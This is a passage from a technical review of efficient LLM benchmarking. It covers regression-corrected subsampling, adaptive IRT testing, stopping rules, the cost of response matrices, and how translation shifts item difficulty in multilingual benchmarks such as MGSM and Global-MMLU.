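Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of 50 items drawn at random from a 12,000-item benchmark. The predictions average 62% for the tested items and 66% for the rest, which suggests that the sample was about 4 points harder than the rest of the benchmark. The estimate is therefore raised from 60% to 64%.

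The subtraction protects against bad predictions. If the predictions are all 10 points too low because the target model is stronger than the source models, the error cancels out. If the source models' answers don't help at all and every item gets the same prediction, the correction is zero and the estimate is the ordinary sample average.

The possible gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the target's actual results. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by at most a quarter, which lowers the typical error by about 13%. With 50 items, the measured reductions averaged 30.4% for similar targets and 12.6% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reduction for stronger targets was 2.3%.

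For similar targets, regression on 50 random items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 random items. This doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that no method beat a random sample with twice as many items. The claim does hold for stronger targets, where the average error was 4.0 points for AIPW with 50 items and 3.1 for 100 random items. So for a model that might set a record, the safest way to improve the estimate is to test more items.

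### Choosing items as a regression problem

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that the prediction step matters a great deal, but find that choosing the items well also helps. They treat each item as a possible input to a formula that predicts the full score. Choosing items is then a case of *feature selection*, picking a few useful inputs out of thousands, which statisticians have studied for decades.

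The selection method, *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR), adds items one at a time. Each new item should have answers that are informative about a model's total score but overlap little with the information from items already chosen. In the toy matrix, items 1 and 2 have identical answers, so once the test includes one, the other adds nothing. The prediction step is a form of ridge regression that also considers pairs of items, since getting two particular items right may be more informative than the two answers taken separately.

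They tested this on 13 English benchmarks with 15, 30 or 50 source models, keeping 5% to 15% of the items. With 30 or more source models, the combination had the smallest errors and the best rankings. With 15, it couldn't reliably identify the useful items, and the *tinyBenchmarks* blend had smaller errors. Adding the new prediction step to Anchor Points also improved its results, without changing how it chose items.

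Even this method tended to score the weakest models too high and the strongest too low. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models much better or worse than the source models, because such models may get every question in the subset right or every one wrong. When they tried to predict stronger models' scores from weaker models, an AIPW-type correction did best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Leaving whole model families out of the sources hurt the new method less. Its lead narrowed, but it generally remained the best.

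### Refreshing the source models

The pool of source models doesn't have to stay weak. *tinyBenchmarks* recommends periodically reselecting the items and re-estimating their parameters with newer models. This would improve the estimates for most new models, because few of them outscore every earlier model. Even for a model that does, Zhang and colleagues' experiment is probably too pessimistic. It left a gap between the weakest half and the strongest 30%, while a new leader is often only slightly ahead of the previous one.

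Refreshing the subset can't remove the problem for the strongest model, because no stronger source model exists. It also requires running the strongest available models on the full benchmark, and these tend to be the most expensive.

A second answer is that many tests don't involve record-breaking models. Bowyer and colleagues have in mind developers who compare checkpoints or try small changes to a model, and Vivek and colleagues say they don't want to replace large benchmarks. The argument is convincing for variants of a known model, but less so for checkpoints, which usually improve during training. If the only source models are early checkpoints, later ones will usually be stronger than all of them. The source models should therefore include finished models at least as good as the developer expects the new one to become.

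A tester who isn't sure how strong a model is can draw the items at random. The tester can then always use the model's average score on those items as an estimate, and AIPW can improve on it if earlier models' answers are available. If the subset was chosen by clustering or mRMR, the average score may be badly biased, so the tester has to rely on the method's own estimate.

### The price of the response matrix

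Public leaderboards provide the source models' answers for popular English tests, and most published savings leave out the cost of producing those answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new and private benchmarks need full runs first, but they expect later savings to offset the cost of those runs.

Whether such a method saves compute overall depends on what the tester would have done otherwise. Suppose it needs 30 source models on MMLU-ProX. At Xuan and colleagues' rate of around 300 GPU hours per model, the response matrix would take about 9,000 GPU hours for all 29 languages, or about 310 for one. With almost 300 source models, as *tinyBenchmarks* used, all 29 languages would take nearly 90,000. If the tester would otherwise run the full benchmark on every new model, the method soon saves more compute than the matrix took, as in the earlier example with 20 source models.

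Recovering the cost of the full runs takes many more new models if the alternative is a random sample. If 588 selected items are as accurate as 1,176 random ones, which is a generous assumption, selection saves 588 items per new model, or 5% of a full run. It then takes 600 new models to save as many items as 30 full runs use. If 50 selected items replace 100 random ones, it takes about 7,000 new models. Even if the source models cost only a tenth as much to run as the new ones, the figures are 60 and 700. It therefore rarely makes sense to build a response matrix just to choose a subset. The methods are worth using when the answers already exist, or when someone needs the full runs for another purpose.

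In most languages, few answers from earlier models exist. *tinyBenchmarks* had answers from 395 models and *metabench* from over 5,000. In contrast, Xuan and colleagues ran 36 models on MMLU-ProX, and Singh and colleagues ranked 14 on Global-MMLU. Thirty-six models might be just enough for the regression approach if their answers to individual items are available, though most new models are probably stronger than many of them. A language outside these benchmarks may have no recorded answers.

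*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method for using incomplete records. The method converts each model's saved responses into numbers and uses them to position the models relative to one another, even if they answered different questions. It then predicts a new model's score from its position. This could help in a language where different groups have each run a few models on parts of a benchmark, but the method still needs some responses to learn from.

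Even a complete matrix may contain little information if the source models are weak in the language. When a model guesses among four options, its results on two unrelated items match 62.5% of the time, because it usually gets both wrong. Items can then look similar by chance, and those grouped together for this reason won't behave alike for a new model that knows the language better.

The cheapest option is to select items using earlier models' answers to the English questions, then test new models on translations of those items. If the English answers already exist, the earlier models don't need to be run again. However, this method assumes that questions with similar patterns of answers across models in English also have similar patterns in Hindi or Yoruba.

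## Choosing the next question while the test is running

TailoredBench adjusts its choice of questions once, after the new model has answered ten. *Adaptive testing* uses the answers so far to choose each new question. The idea comes from educational testing, where a computer gives a pupil a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

### Four questions to one model

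An adaptive test needs a *calibrated item bank*, a set of items whose difficulty and discrimination the tester has already estimated from source models' answers. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unasked item with the most information at that ability.
3. Ask the item and mark the answer.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

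Suppose every item in the bank has a discrimination of 1.5, and there is an item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty. The most informative item is then the one closest to the current estimate. Before the first answer, the program assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each answer, it takes the most probable ability as its new estimate:

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
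|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Without the starting assumption, the ability estimate would be infinite after the first right answer, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. The fifth question would have a difficulty of 0.8, and about 15 more questions would bring the standard error down to 0.30. That standard error corresponds to a reliability of 1 − 0.30² = 0.91 under the formula in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to medical benchmarks.

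The share of right answers is a poor measure of ability in an adaptive test, because each model gets questions at its own level. If guessing is impossible, strong and weak models both answer about half their questions correctly. The test result is therefore the ability estimate, and a tester who wants a benchmark score has to calculate it from that estimate and the item parameters.

### Fluid Benchmarking: following a model through training

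Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this loop to track models during training, when their performance can range from near-random to strong. They calibrated six English benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, on the published answers of 102 source models. They excluded fine-tuned and merged models because clusters of near-copies could distort the item parameters. They also excluded any relatives of the six models they planned to test. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints of each of those six models, using 10 to 500 items per benchmark.

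Their goal wasn't to reproduce full-benchmark accuracy. They used three other measures:

- *Rank distance* is how far a model's rank on the short test is from its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill, for example ARC Challenge and MMLU.
- *Variation* is the total movement of the score between checkpoints, divided by its net change over training. A steadily rising curve has a value of about 1.
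- *Correlation with training* shows whether the score keeps rising as training continues. A low value can mean that the benchmark is saturated.

| Items | Method | Rank distance | Variation | Correlation with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Adaptive | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
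| 100 | Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Adaptive | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Random items, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random items, IRT ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Adaptive | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

With 100 items, using IRT ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing the items adaptively produced most of the reduction in variation. The fixed 100-item subsets of *tinyBenchmarks* had a rank distance of 9.8, close to the adaptive test's, but their variation was 30.5, higher than with random items.

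The exact variation figures may be unreliable. Full-benchmark accuracy had a variation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, although a full benchmark can't be noisier than a sample of itself. This is probably because the measure divides by net change, which inflates the result when a model hardly improves. But the adaptive test had lower variation for almost every combination of model, benchmark and test length, which is convincing evidence that it reduces noise.

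Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination and therefore provide little information. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

A model stronger than all the source models is still a problem, because the test soon reaches items that no source model got right, which the calibration can't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item parameters regularly.

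### ATLAS: stopping at a chosen precision

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks how well an adaptive test recovers the full-benchmark results of finished models. Its method, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model and picks each question at random from the five most informative, so that the same few questions don't appear in every test. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

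They calibrated five English benchmarks on 3,467 to 4,680 models each, then tested 386 to 521 others. With the limit set at 0.1, the average errors were:

| Benchmark | Items asked by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Score error in points, ATLAS | Score error in points, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
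| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimated ability as well as or better than 100 random items on every benchmark, but it was less successful at recovering scores. On HellaSwag its error was smaller than the random sample's, with fewer than half the items, but on GSM8K its error was 1.3 points larger. Using fewer items doesn't explain the GSM8K gap, since 70 random items would have an error of about 3.1 points by the square-root rule. A tester who needs the GSM8K score would do better with a random sample.

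The standard errors also look too small. If the true standard error were 0.1, the average error in ability would be about 0.08, but it was 0.15 or more on three of the five benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from using one formula for the adaptive estimate and another for the full-benchmark ability. With the same formula for both, the error fell to 0.087 on HellaSwag but stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Another likely cause is that the program tends to choose items whose discrimination was overestimated.

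ATLAS was somewhat less accurate on newer models. Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The ability error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 and the score error from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

### Translations and summaries

The formulas so far need answers that are either right or wrong. A translation or summary usually gets a score between 0 and 1, from a program that compares it with a reference text or from another model acting as judge. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such scores. They kept the IRT curve but let it predict the average score μ instead of the chance of a right answer. Actual scores vary around μ with variance *k*μ(1−μ), where *k* measures how noisy the scoring is. The information from one answer is then approximately

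`I = μ(1−μ) / k`

Under the Rasch model, *k* is 1 for a right-or-wrong answer, which provides at most 0.25 units of information. In these experiments *k* was typically about 0.1, so one graded answer could provide ten times as much information.

Balkır and colleagues also stop according to the ranking, not each model's own precision. After every answer, the program calculates how likely it is that each model is better than the one ranked just below it:

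`P(A better than B) = Φ( (θ_A − θ_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) )`

Here Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. If the abilities are 0.6 and 0.2 and both standard errors are 0.15, the probability is 97%, just below the method's default threshold of 97.5%. The program then asks one of the two models another question, favouring the one that is cheaper to run or whose ability is less certain. Pairs still unsettled when the budget runs out count as ties.

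The experiment used 21 models and five datasets, some scored in more than one way. In each trial, the program was calibrated on 17 models and then ranked the other four. It asked each model about 22 questions, or 2% of the full evaluation. The Kendall correlation between its ranking and the full ranking averaged 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items and 0.71 for a fixed subset of highly discriminating items. A correlation of 0.75 means that about one pair of models in eight was in the wrong order.

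When the program ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. But that figure covers only about half of the comparisons, because the program rated the other 51% as ties. With the full datasets, only 26% were unsettled.

The adaptive method did better than the fixed subset on three models from families not used in the calibration, with an average correlation of 0.76 against 0.63. On both versions of TruthfulQA, the fixed subset's ranking of these models correlated negatively with the correct ranking.

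### Learning which question to ask

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, replaced IRT with two neural networks. The first takes the text of each question, converted into a list of numbers, and the target model's results so far. It predicts the results on all the remaining questions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The second network chooses the next question. It is trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means trial and error with rewards, on models whose answers are all on record. Each time it picks a question, the program reveals the answer and gives a reward based on how much the predictions for the other questions improve. After many training runs, it can choose questions for a new model without access to the remaining answers.

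Li, Ma and colleagues trained the method for MMLU on 1,000 models and tested it on newer ones. With 100 of the 14,042 questions, it estimated the overall score with an average error of 1.3 points. When the 100 questions were chosen at random, the error was 4.2 points using the plain average and 1.8 using the first network's predictions. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting the missing answers, as Zhang and colleagues found for fixed subsets.

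Choosing the question with the most uncertain prediction worked poorly because it explored too little of the benchmark. The learned policy did better, but it needed more questions to reach the same error when the new models came from different kinds of developers than the training models.

The method can also choose questions that no source model has answered, because it uses the text of the questions. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this by hiding all results for 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Their policy was still the best of those compared, but its error was larger than with complete records. A newly translated test would pose a similar problem, and the program that converts text into numbers would also have to represent the new language well.

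### Saving annotators' time

Human judgment is often the expensive part of evaluating translations. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for ways to send annotators fewer texts. Every system still translates every text, and an automatic metric scores the translations. A program then picks texts that should help rank the systems, such as those where the metric's ranking agrees with its ranking over the whole test.

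On nine language pairs from a 2023 translation competition, including Czech to Ukrainian and Hebrew to English, this selection needed 71% as many texts as random sampling to rank the systems equally well. A variant that uses only the source texts, and so could also avoid translating the rest, needed 79%. Both figures are relative to a random sample, not to a complete human evaluation, although according to the paper's abstract, 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it.

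Judging one text can take under ten seconds or over three minutes, and texts that are hard for the systems tend to take longer, so using fewer texts doesn't always mean less work. When Zouhar and colleagues compared selections with the same estimated annotation time, agreement with the full ranking was 94.4–94.8%, against 93.9% for random sampling. The selection also depends on a good metric. Selecting texts with metrics that only compare strings of characters or words worked no better than random sampling, which is a problem for languages that have no better metric.

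The program chooses all the texts before anyone judges them, so this isn't adaptive testing. Annotators often work in parallel or for an outside company, so waiting for each judgment before choosing the next text would be impractical. The program can sort the texts by usefulness, and the annotators can work down the list until the money runs out.

### When to stop, and why close models need so many questions

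A tester can also use fewer questions by drawing them at random and stopping once the result is clear, but checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If two models are equally good and the tester checks for a significant difference five times at equal intervals, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's method, a correction from clinical trials that sets a stricter threshold for every check. With five checks, the gap has to be at least 2.41 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single check. The test can stop early if there is a clear winner, but if a close contest runs to the end, the gap has to be 23% larger than in a test with a single check.

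The same framework supports several reasons to stop:

- the score's margin of error is small enough;
- one model is significantly better;
- the two models are so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice;
- a model is clearly above or below a required score;
- a useful improvement has become unlikely;
- more questions would hardly narrow the margin.

Arviv and colleagues tested these rules on 206 models that process both images and text. They needed 20% of the 14,400 items to measure scores to within ±2.5 points, and about half to measure them to within ±1.5 points. When they discarded models below 60 points early and measured the rest to within ±2 points, they needed 30% of the items, compared with 50% without the early cut-off.

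They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the items. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and 24% of all pairs remained unsettled even after every item had been used. Stopping rules can't avoid this, because halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed. A tester can save items on a close pair by deciding in advance that a gap of up to 2 points doesn't matter, and stopping once the data show that the gap is smaller.

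*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that choosing items adaptively can invalidate a stopping rule designed for randomly drawn items. ATLAS avoids assuming random draws by using the IRT standard error to decide when to stop, but that decision is only as reliable as the item parameters.

### The price of adapting

An adaptive test takes longer to run because the choice of each question depends on the previous answer. If a reasoning model takes a minute per answer, 41 questions take 41 minutes, whereas the tester can send all the questions in a fixed test at once. Discounts for accepting a delay of several hours become almost useless, because every answer could take that long. Asking ten questions at a time would save time, but the test would adapt less often. The tester can also run the tests for different models in parallel.

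Comparisons between models also become less direct. Pairs of models tested with ATLAS shared only 11–24% of their questions on average, so comparing their answers question by question helps little, as with TailoredBench. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of which questions each model received, because nobody can reproduce the result without one.

Calibration takes the most computation. Balkır and colleagues ran each of their 17 source models at four settings, which took as much computation as 68 full evaluations. Compared with running the full benchmark, their method makes up for this after about 70 new evaluations. Compared with running a random sample, it needs far more, as fixed subsets do.

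### What a multilingual version would have to decide

The evidence for adaptive testing comes almost entirely from English. Hofmann and colleagues and Li, Tang and colleagues used only English benchmarks, and Li, Ma and colleagues used mostly English ones. Balkır and colleagues included one other language, Turkish, in a test of translation into English. On that test, the adaptive method beat random sampling but lost to the fixed subset. Its correlation was 0.76 compared with 0.93 for the subset under one metric, and 0.67 compared with 0.80 under the other. Zouhar and colleagues covered nine language pairs but chose the items in advance. None of these studies ran an adaptive test on parallel items.

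There may be enough source models for a first attempt at calibration. Dhar and colleagues collected answers from 102 models to MGSM in 11 languages and from 103 models to 400 Global-MMLU questions in each of seven languages. Hofmann and colleagues had no more source models than this. However, all of the models Dhar and colleagues used have fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the calibration would be least reliable for the strongest new models. A tester would also have to decide whether to calibrate each language separately or reuse the question parameters estimated in English. If translation changes those parameters, reusing them would lead the test to choose poorly suited questions.

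The next decision is whether to estimate one ability for the model across all languages or a separate one for each language. At 20 questions per ability, separate estimates for 15 languages take 300 questions, compared with 20 for a shared estimate. But a shared estimate can hide a weakness. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability across all six benchmarks, one model's estimated ability rose during training even as its answers on TruthfulQA became less truthful. A shared estimate across languages could miss a decline in Yoruba in the same way.

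A compromise is to start the test in each language with an ability estimate based on the model's results in the others. If a model's ability in one language typically differs by 0.5 from what its results in other languages would predict, this starting estimate provides 1/0.5² = 4 units of information, as much as about seven well-chosen questions with a discrimination of 1.5. But it also pulls each language's estimate towards the predicted value, so an unusually weak language would look better than it is until there are enough answers to outweigh the starting estimate.

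The program also needs a rule for translations, because a translation of a question it has already asked adds less information than the IRT formula implies. To estimate an average across languages, it should favor questions it hasn't yet asked in any language. To measure the gap between French and Zulu, it should ask the same questions in both, even though a question at the right level in French may be too hard in Zulu.

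Finally, the stopping rule has to allow for languages in which a model is mostly guessing. If four-option items with a discrimination of 1.5 are two units too hard for the model, reducing the standard error to 0.30 takes almost 900 of them. If the bank has nothing easier, evaluators should stop the test at a fixed maximum number of items and report that the items were too hard to measure the model's ability in that language.

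## Whether a question keeps its difficulty when it is translated

Using models' English answers to choose questions for other languages works only if a question keeps its difficulty and discrimination in translation. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a question is equally difficult in every language, which they call "translation equivalence". Dhar and colleagues directly tested how much a question's IRT properties change in translation.

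### A harder language and a harder question

A model can do worse in a whole language even if every question keeps its difficulty when translated. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*P*/(1−*P*)), equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the model's ability is lower in Swahili than in English and the difficulties stay the same, the log-odds fall by the same amount on every question.

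*Differential item functioning* (DIF) means that an item is easier or harder in one language than that language's overall difficulty explains. Suppose a model's ability is 1.0 in English and 0.2 in Swahili, and three questions all have a difficulty of 0 in English:

| Question | Chance correct in English | Chance correct in Swahili | Shift in difficulty beyond the language's own |
|---|---|---|---|
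| A | 73% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 30% | +1.05 |
| C | 73% | 73% | −0.80 |

Question A has no DIF. The model does much worse on it in Swahili, but the drop is exactly what its lower ability in Swahili predicts. Question B has DIF because it became harder in translation. Question C also has DIF, even though the model does equally well on it in both languages, because the model's lower ability in Swahili should have led to a worse result.

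The general requirement is *measurement invariance*. In the definition that *Position* gives, the distribution of answers depends on ability alone, not on the group:

`P(correct | ability, language) = P(correct | ability)`

Educational researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. Dhar and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, who traced differential item functioning (DIF) in a translated aptitude test to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity. International school comparisons such as PISA and TIMSS have procedures for finding and removing questions whose difficulty changes in translation. Different pupils answer the Finnish and French versions of PISA, whereas the same language model can answer both. But the model's ability also differs between the two languages, so a tester still has to determine whether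 it fails a question because it is weaker in that language or because the question is bad.

### How well difficulty and discrimination carry over

Dhar and colleagues fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models to the answers of their roughly 100 small models, separately for each of the 11 languages in MGSM and the seven in Global-MMLU. On Global-MMLU, they also did this for each of six subject areas.

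To compare the results, they ranked the questions by difficulty in each language and calculated Kendall's *W*, which measures the agreement between several rankings at once. It is 1 if all the rankings are the same. With *m* languages, it is tied to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of languages:

`average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)`

Unrelated rankings therefore give a *W* of about 1/*m*, or 0.09 for 11 languages, and not 0.

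| Item property | *W*, MGSM | Average correlation, MGSM | Average correlation, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (three-parameter model) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A question's difficulty carries over moderately well in translation, but its discrimination, or how well it separates strong models from weak ones, hardly carries over at all. Noisy estimates explain only a little of why discrimination carries over so poorly. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately in the same language, the two sets of discriminations correlated at about 0.6. A question may therefore separate strong models from weak ones reliably in English but fail to do so in Japanese.

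Agreement also depends on the pair of languages. On MGSM, the correlation between difficulties was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. When all the Indo-European languages are removed, the average correlation, by the formula above, falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global-MMLU. The lower figures are more relevant to a test for languages such as Swahili, Japanese and Chinese. Dhar and colleagues removed the Indo-European languages to check whether related languages were inflating the overall agreement. They concluded that there was no inflation, because *W* rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56 on MGSM and from 0.59 to 0.61 on Global-MMLU. But *W* tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings.

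### Testing one question at a time

These averages don't reveal which questions have shifted. To find out, Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English in four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model separately in the two languages.
2. Choose as anchor items the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varies least across all languages. An anchor item here links two scales and doesn't stand for a group of similar questions.
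3. Shift one scale so that the anchor items line up with their English versions. This removes the language's overall difficulty.
4. For every other question, compare the two difficulties, and flag the question if the difference is too large to be chance. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

Suppose the anchor items are 0.8 units harder in Swahili on average, and another question has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 2.1 in Swahili. The raw difference is 1.9, so the question's own shift is 1.1. With about 100 models, the standard error of that shift is at least 0.28, so the test would flag it. Shifts much below 0.6 would usually go undetected.

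On MGSM, the test flagged an average of 48% of the questions it examined, with Swahili and Telugu highest at 63%. On Global-MMLU the average was 32%, but this depends heavily on Swahili:

| Language | Questions flagged, Global-MMLU | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

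Without Swahili, the average would be 24%. Dhar and colleagues report that for a model with an even chance of answering a flagged question correctly, that chance shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

The percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they leave out the anchor items, which are the most stable questions by design. On MGSM, the 48% flagged is 90 of the 187 questions examined, or 36% of the whole test. The standard errors also treat the models as independent. Dhar and colleagues took the highest-ranked compatible models from a public leaderboard and don't mention removing near-copies, a step Hofmann and colleagues took when they calibrated their adaptive test. If 100 related models were only as informative as 25 unrelated ones, the true standard errors would be twice as large, and many of the flagged shifts could be quirks of a few model families.

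Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine (average correlation 0.59) than in the other subjects (0.49), yet STEM had the highest share of flagged questions (45%) and the humanities had the lowest (24%). Both can be true because a question's difficulty can shift a lot without changing its rank if the difficulties are widely spread. Shifts are also easier to detect on questions that divide the models than on questions that nearly all of them get right. Dhar and colleagues describe STEM questions as more stable across languages, but their results support this only for rankings.

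### Why difficulty shifts

Translation errors can change a question. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found such errors in MGSM, even though professionals had translated it. One English problem asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English but "5 times less" in German. A model that understands German perfectly will get these wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16 of the 250 German questions in the original version and none in the corrected one. A few of the errors were already in the English.

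Marking errors can look the same in the data. A widely used MGSM marking program reads a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. This makes the question appear harder in French when it isn't, and it affects only questions with certain kinds of answers. Better answer extraction alone raised GPT-5's French score from 80% to 90%, and also correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali numerals, which the program failed to match with the answer key. Reading them correctly raised its score from 45% to 86%.

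After both corrections, the gaps between languages almost disappeared for the strongest models. This is partly because Peter and colleagues retranslated or reworded questions until strong models could solve them. But weaker models also improved. Gemma 3 12B, for example, gained 6.4 points in German.

Faulty translations do more harm in a short test because the number included varies by chance. A model that gets only the 16 faulty German questions wrong scores 93.6% on the full test. On a random subset of 25 questions, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting no faulty questions and scoring 100%, and a one-in-five chance of getting three or more and scoring 88% or less. The English version of the same subset has far fewer faults, so a model that is equally good at both languages could show a gap of 0 or 12 points between them.

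Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how translation errors affect accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and a science test machine-translated into European languages. They had language models mark the errors in 651 translated questions, then compared eight models' results. Depending on which model marked the errors, accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with at least one error, after allowing for whether the tested model had solved the English original. About 63% of the answers were to questions in which GPT-5.2 found a translation error, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points. These results are correlational, and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were.

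They also predicted how the models would rank without errors, and the order hardly changed. But their formula gives every model the same penalty for an error, so it was unlikely to change the order. Whether errors hurt some models more than others is still unknown.

Accurate translation can also change a question's difficulty, because cultural content is easier in some languages than in others. Zhang, Fei and colleagues tested about 80 models in 13 languages on general questions and on questions about local culture, asking each question in both the local language and English. On the general questions, ability was on average 0.79 units lower in the local language, which lowers a 70% chance of a correct answer to 51%. On the cultural questions, the disadvantage was usually smaller and sometimes became an advantage. In Chinese, ability was 0.44 units lower than in English on general questions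 but 0.48 units higher on cultural ones. Using a single ability for Chinese across both kinds of question would therefore make the cultural questions look unusually easy in Chinese.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily through the local language, but translation could explain part of the result. The general questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones. Both effects would make the local language seem more helpful on cultural questions relative to general ones. The team kept only the English versions that native speakers rated highly, which should reduce this problem.

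Serious mistranslations can't account for most of the shifts in difficulty that Dhar and colleagues found. They used the original MGSM, but even in the least affected language their DIF test flagged 64 questions, four times as many as Gemini missed in German. Awkward wording that a strong model can handle may still cause small models to fail, though most models solved a German problem in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". Repeating the DIF test on the corrected MGSM would show how many of the shifts better translation can remove.

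### Choosing questions in one language and using them in another

A tester who only wants to rank models within a language may not need stable difficulties. If a question becomes harder for every model, the models can still finish in the same order. Dhar and colleagues therefore also tested the selection itself. They fitted IRT to 80% of the models in one language and kept the half of the questions with the most item information for a model of average ability. They then ranked the remaining models on those questions, either in the same language or in another, and compared the order with the full test in that language. The table gives median Spearman correlations:

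| How the half was chosen | MGSM, same language | MGSM, other language | Global-MMLU, same language | Global-MMLU, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Three-parameter model | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| At random | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Random selection doesn't depend on answers in any language, so the same baseline applies to both columns of each benchmark. On MGSM, IRT selection was no better than random selection. Half of the 250 questions is enough to rank these models however the questions are chosen, so a correlation of 0.95 or 0.96 between languages does not show that the selection transferred successfully.

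On Global-MMLU, the one-parameter model was clearly better than a random half, while the three-parameter model was only slightly better. Unstable discrimination explains only a small part of the difference between the IRT models. Using just the difficulties from the two-parameter model reduced the correlation in other languages from 0.88 to 0.80, and adding discrimination reduced it to 0.78. Extra parameters also make the fitting more likely to fail, and the small-sample problems that Jiang and colleagues found may apply here too.

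The perfect correlation within one language is suspicious, because half the questions can reproduce the models' ranking exactly only if the other half hardly affects it, for instance if almost every model gets those questions right. The one-parameter method discards such questions first, so its advantage may come mostly from removing questions that were too easy for this group of similar models. A tester can do that without IRT. Dhar and colleagues report that choosing questions by average accuracy worked just as well, with correlations of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global-MMLU in other languages. They say their aim was to test whether IRT parameters carry over, not whether IRT is the best method.

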